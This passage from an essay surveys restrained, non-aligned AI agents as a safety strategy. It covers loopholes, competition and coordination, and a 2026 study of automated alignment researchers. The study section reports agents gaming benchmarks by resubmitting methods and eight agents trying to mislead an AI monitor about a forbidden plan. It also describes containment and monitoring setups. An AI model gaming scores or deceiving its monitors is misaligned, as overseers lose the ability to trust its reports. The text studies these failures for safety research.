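This proposal, unlike the routes to alignment, partly responds to what might happen if alignment succeeded. An aligned agent might impose on the future the values of a few engineers, or of whichever company was most ruthless. Even values chosen by a worldwide vote could be a mistake, and an agent that enforced them forever would leave nobody free to change their mind. Restrained agents would gain little by taking over, so values could go on changing as they always have.

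The definition has a gap, which one reader pointed out by imagining two agents. The first agent's task is to write a detailed plan for maximizing profit, and the second's is to carry out that plan. Each task looks limited, but together the agents pursue the goal the definition forbids. Developers would have to judge whole groups of agents, including the instructions that people pass between them.

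The proposal also has to deal with developers who ignore it. According to the proposal, enough restrained agents could stop an unrestrained one from taking over if the restrained agents disliked the prospect of being dominated, but this would probably take more restrained agents than aligned ones.

### Safe but irrelevant

The main objection to this approach, raised by Byrnes, is that every known way of getting safety without alignment is either implausible or so restrictive that it amounts to not building AGI at all. Meanwhile, another group may be about to build an unrestrained AGI, and a sealed box or a predictor without goals does nothing to stop them. He expects predictors in particular to be too weak, because he believes creative invention requires an agent.

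Critics of the word "safety" also ask for a system that is both safe and relevant, meaning powerful enough to end the period in which a careless developer could destroy the world. They add that anyone who could build such a system with a 50% chance of avoiding mass death would probably have solved most of the alignment problem already. If they are right, tight restraints would leave a system too weak to end that period, and a system with looser restraints would be safe only if it were also roughly aligned.

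The results for the individual designs give this objection considerable support. A quantilizer's harm bound becomes worthless on the hardest problems, MONA would probably have missed Move 37, and Ebtekar and Cohen's performance guarantee may be meaningless for billions of steps. A company that accepts such losses in performance will be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, and it can't expect its restrained system to defeat an unrestrained superintelligence on its own.

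But a restrained system may not have to do that. AIXI Labs suggests that even weakly corrigible agents could help with "hardening the world", which might include finding and fixing flaws in important software before a hostile agent exploits them. That takes a lot of competent work, but perhaps no plan that a human expert couldn't understand. Byrnes himself favors several layers of protection and thinks containment helps a little. The value of this kind of help depends on the balance between attack and defense. If an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, defenders with weaker agents could still lose.

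The other reply is that people could remove the competition. If every developer accepted the same limits, no one would fall behind. In a comment on the lab's announcement, someone speaking for AIXI Labs wrote that coordination now seemed even more important than technical alignment. The commenter reasoned that people who coordinated could pause AI or release only aligned systems, and that even a working method of alignment could become a weapon without coordination. Altair likewise thinks that one more person would usually do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on theory.

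Bengio and colleagues are less hopeful. They think regulations and treaties can reduce the risk of rogue systems but can't eliminate it. A critic might also ask why people who could coordinate this well would need restrained systems at all. One answer is that developers would give up less by switching to restrained systems than by building nothing, so an agreement to switch would be easier to keep. However, inspectors would find it harder to verify that a rival's agent has a short time horizon than that the rival's computers are off.

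### What ordinary agents achieved in 2026

An August study by researchers connected with Anthropic provides some evidence about partial usefulness. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten faults out of small open models, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault at the same time. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and checked its scores on several benchmarks.

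The methods worked on all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

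In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The trial resembles the plan Bowkis and colleagues worry about, in which one system helps align its successor.

Chen and colleagues relied on containment; none of these agents was restrained in the sense used here. The operating system kept the hidden test data out of reach, one AI monitor read each program before it ran, and another checked the records afterward. The monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the agents that cheated had resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. The count excludes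 any cheating the monitors missed, and the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

So developers don't need a restrained system to get useful alignment research, at least of this kind and at this level of ability. That removes one reason to wait for the Scientist AI. It also slightly weakens the claim that only a brilliant, unrestrained agent could contribute, because the agents succeeded through many short experiments with clear scores, and each attempt began in a fresh session with only notes from earlier ones. A short-horizon agent might do much of the same work, but the study didn't test one, so it doesn't show how much less useful the restraint would make an agent.

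The study provides much less evidence about the harder parts of alignment. All ten faults already had benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to check. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also expect some failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make experiments slower and could let capability improve faster than alignment. If no benchmark exists for a failure, the agents have no score to improve, and people have to decide whether to believe an argument. A trustworthy researcher without goals would be most valuable in those cases, but its honest mistakes would also be hardest to find, so it would face the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe.
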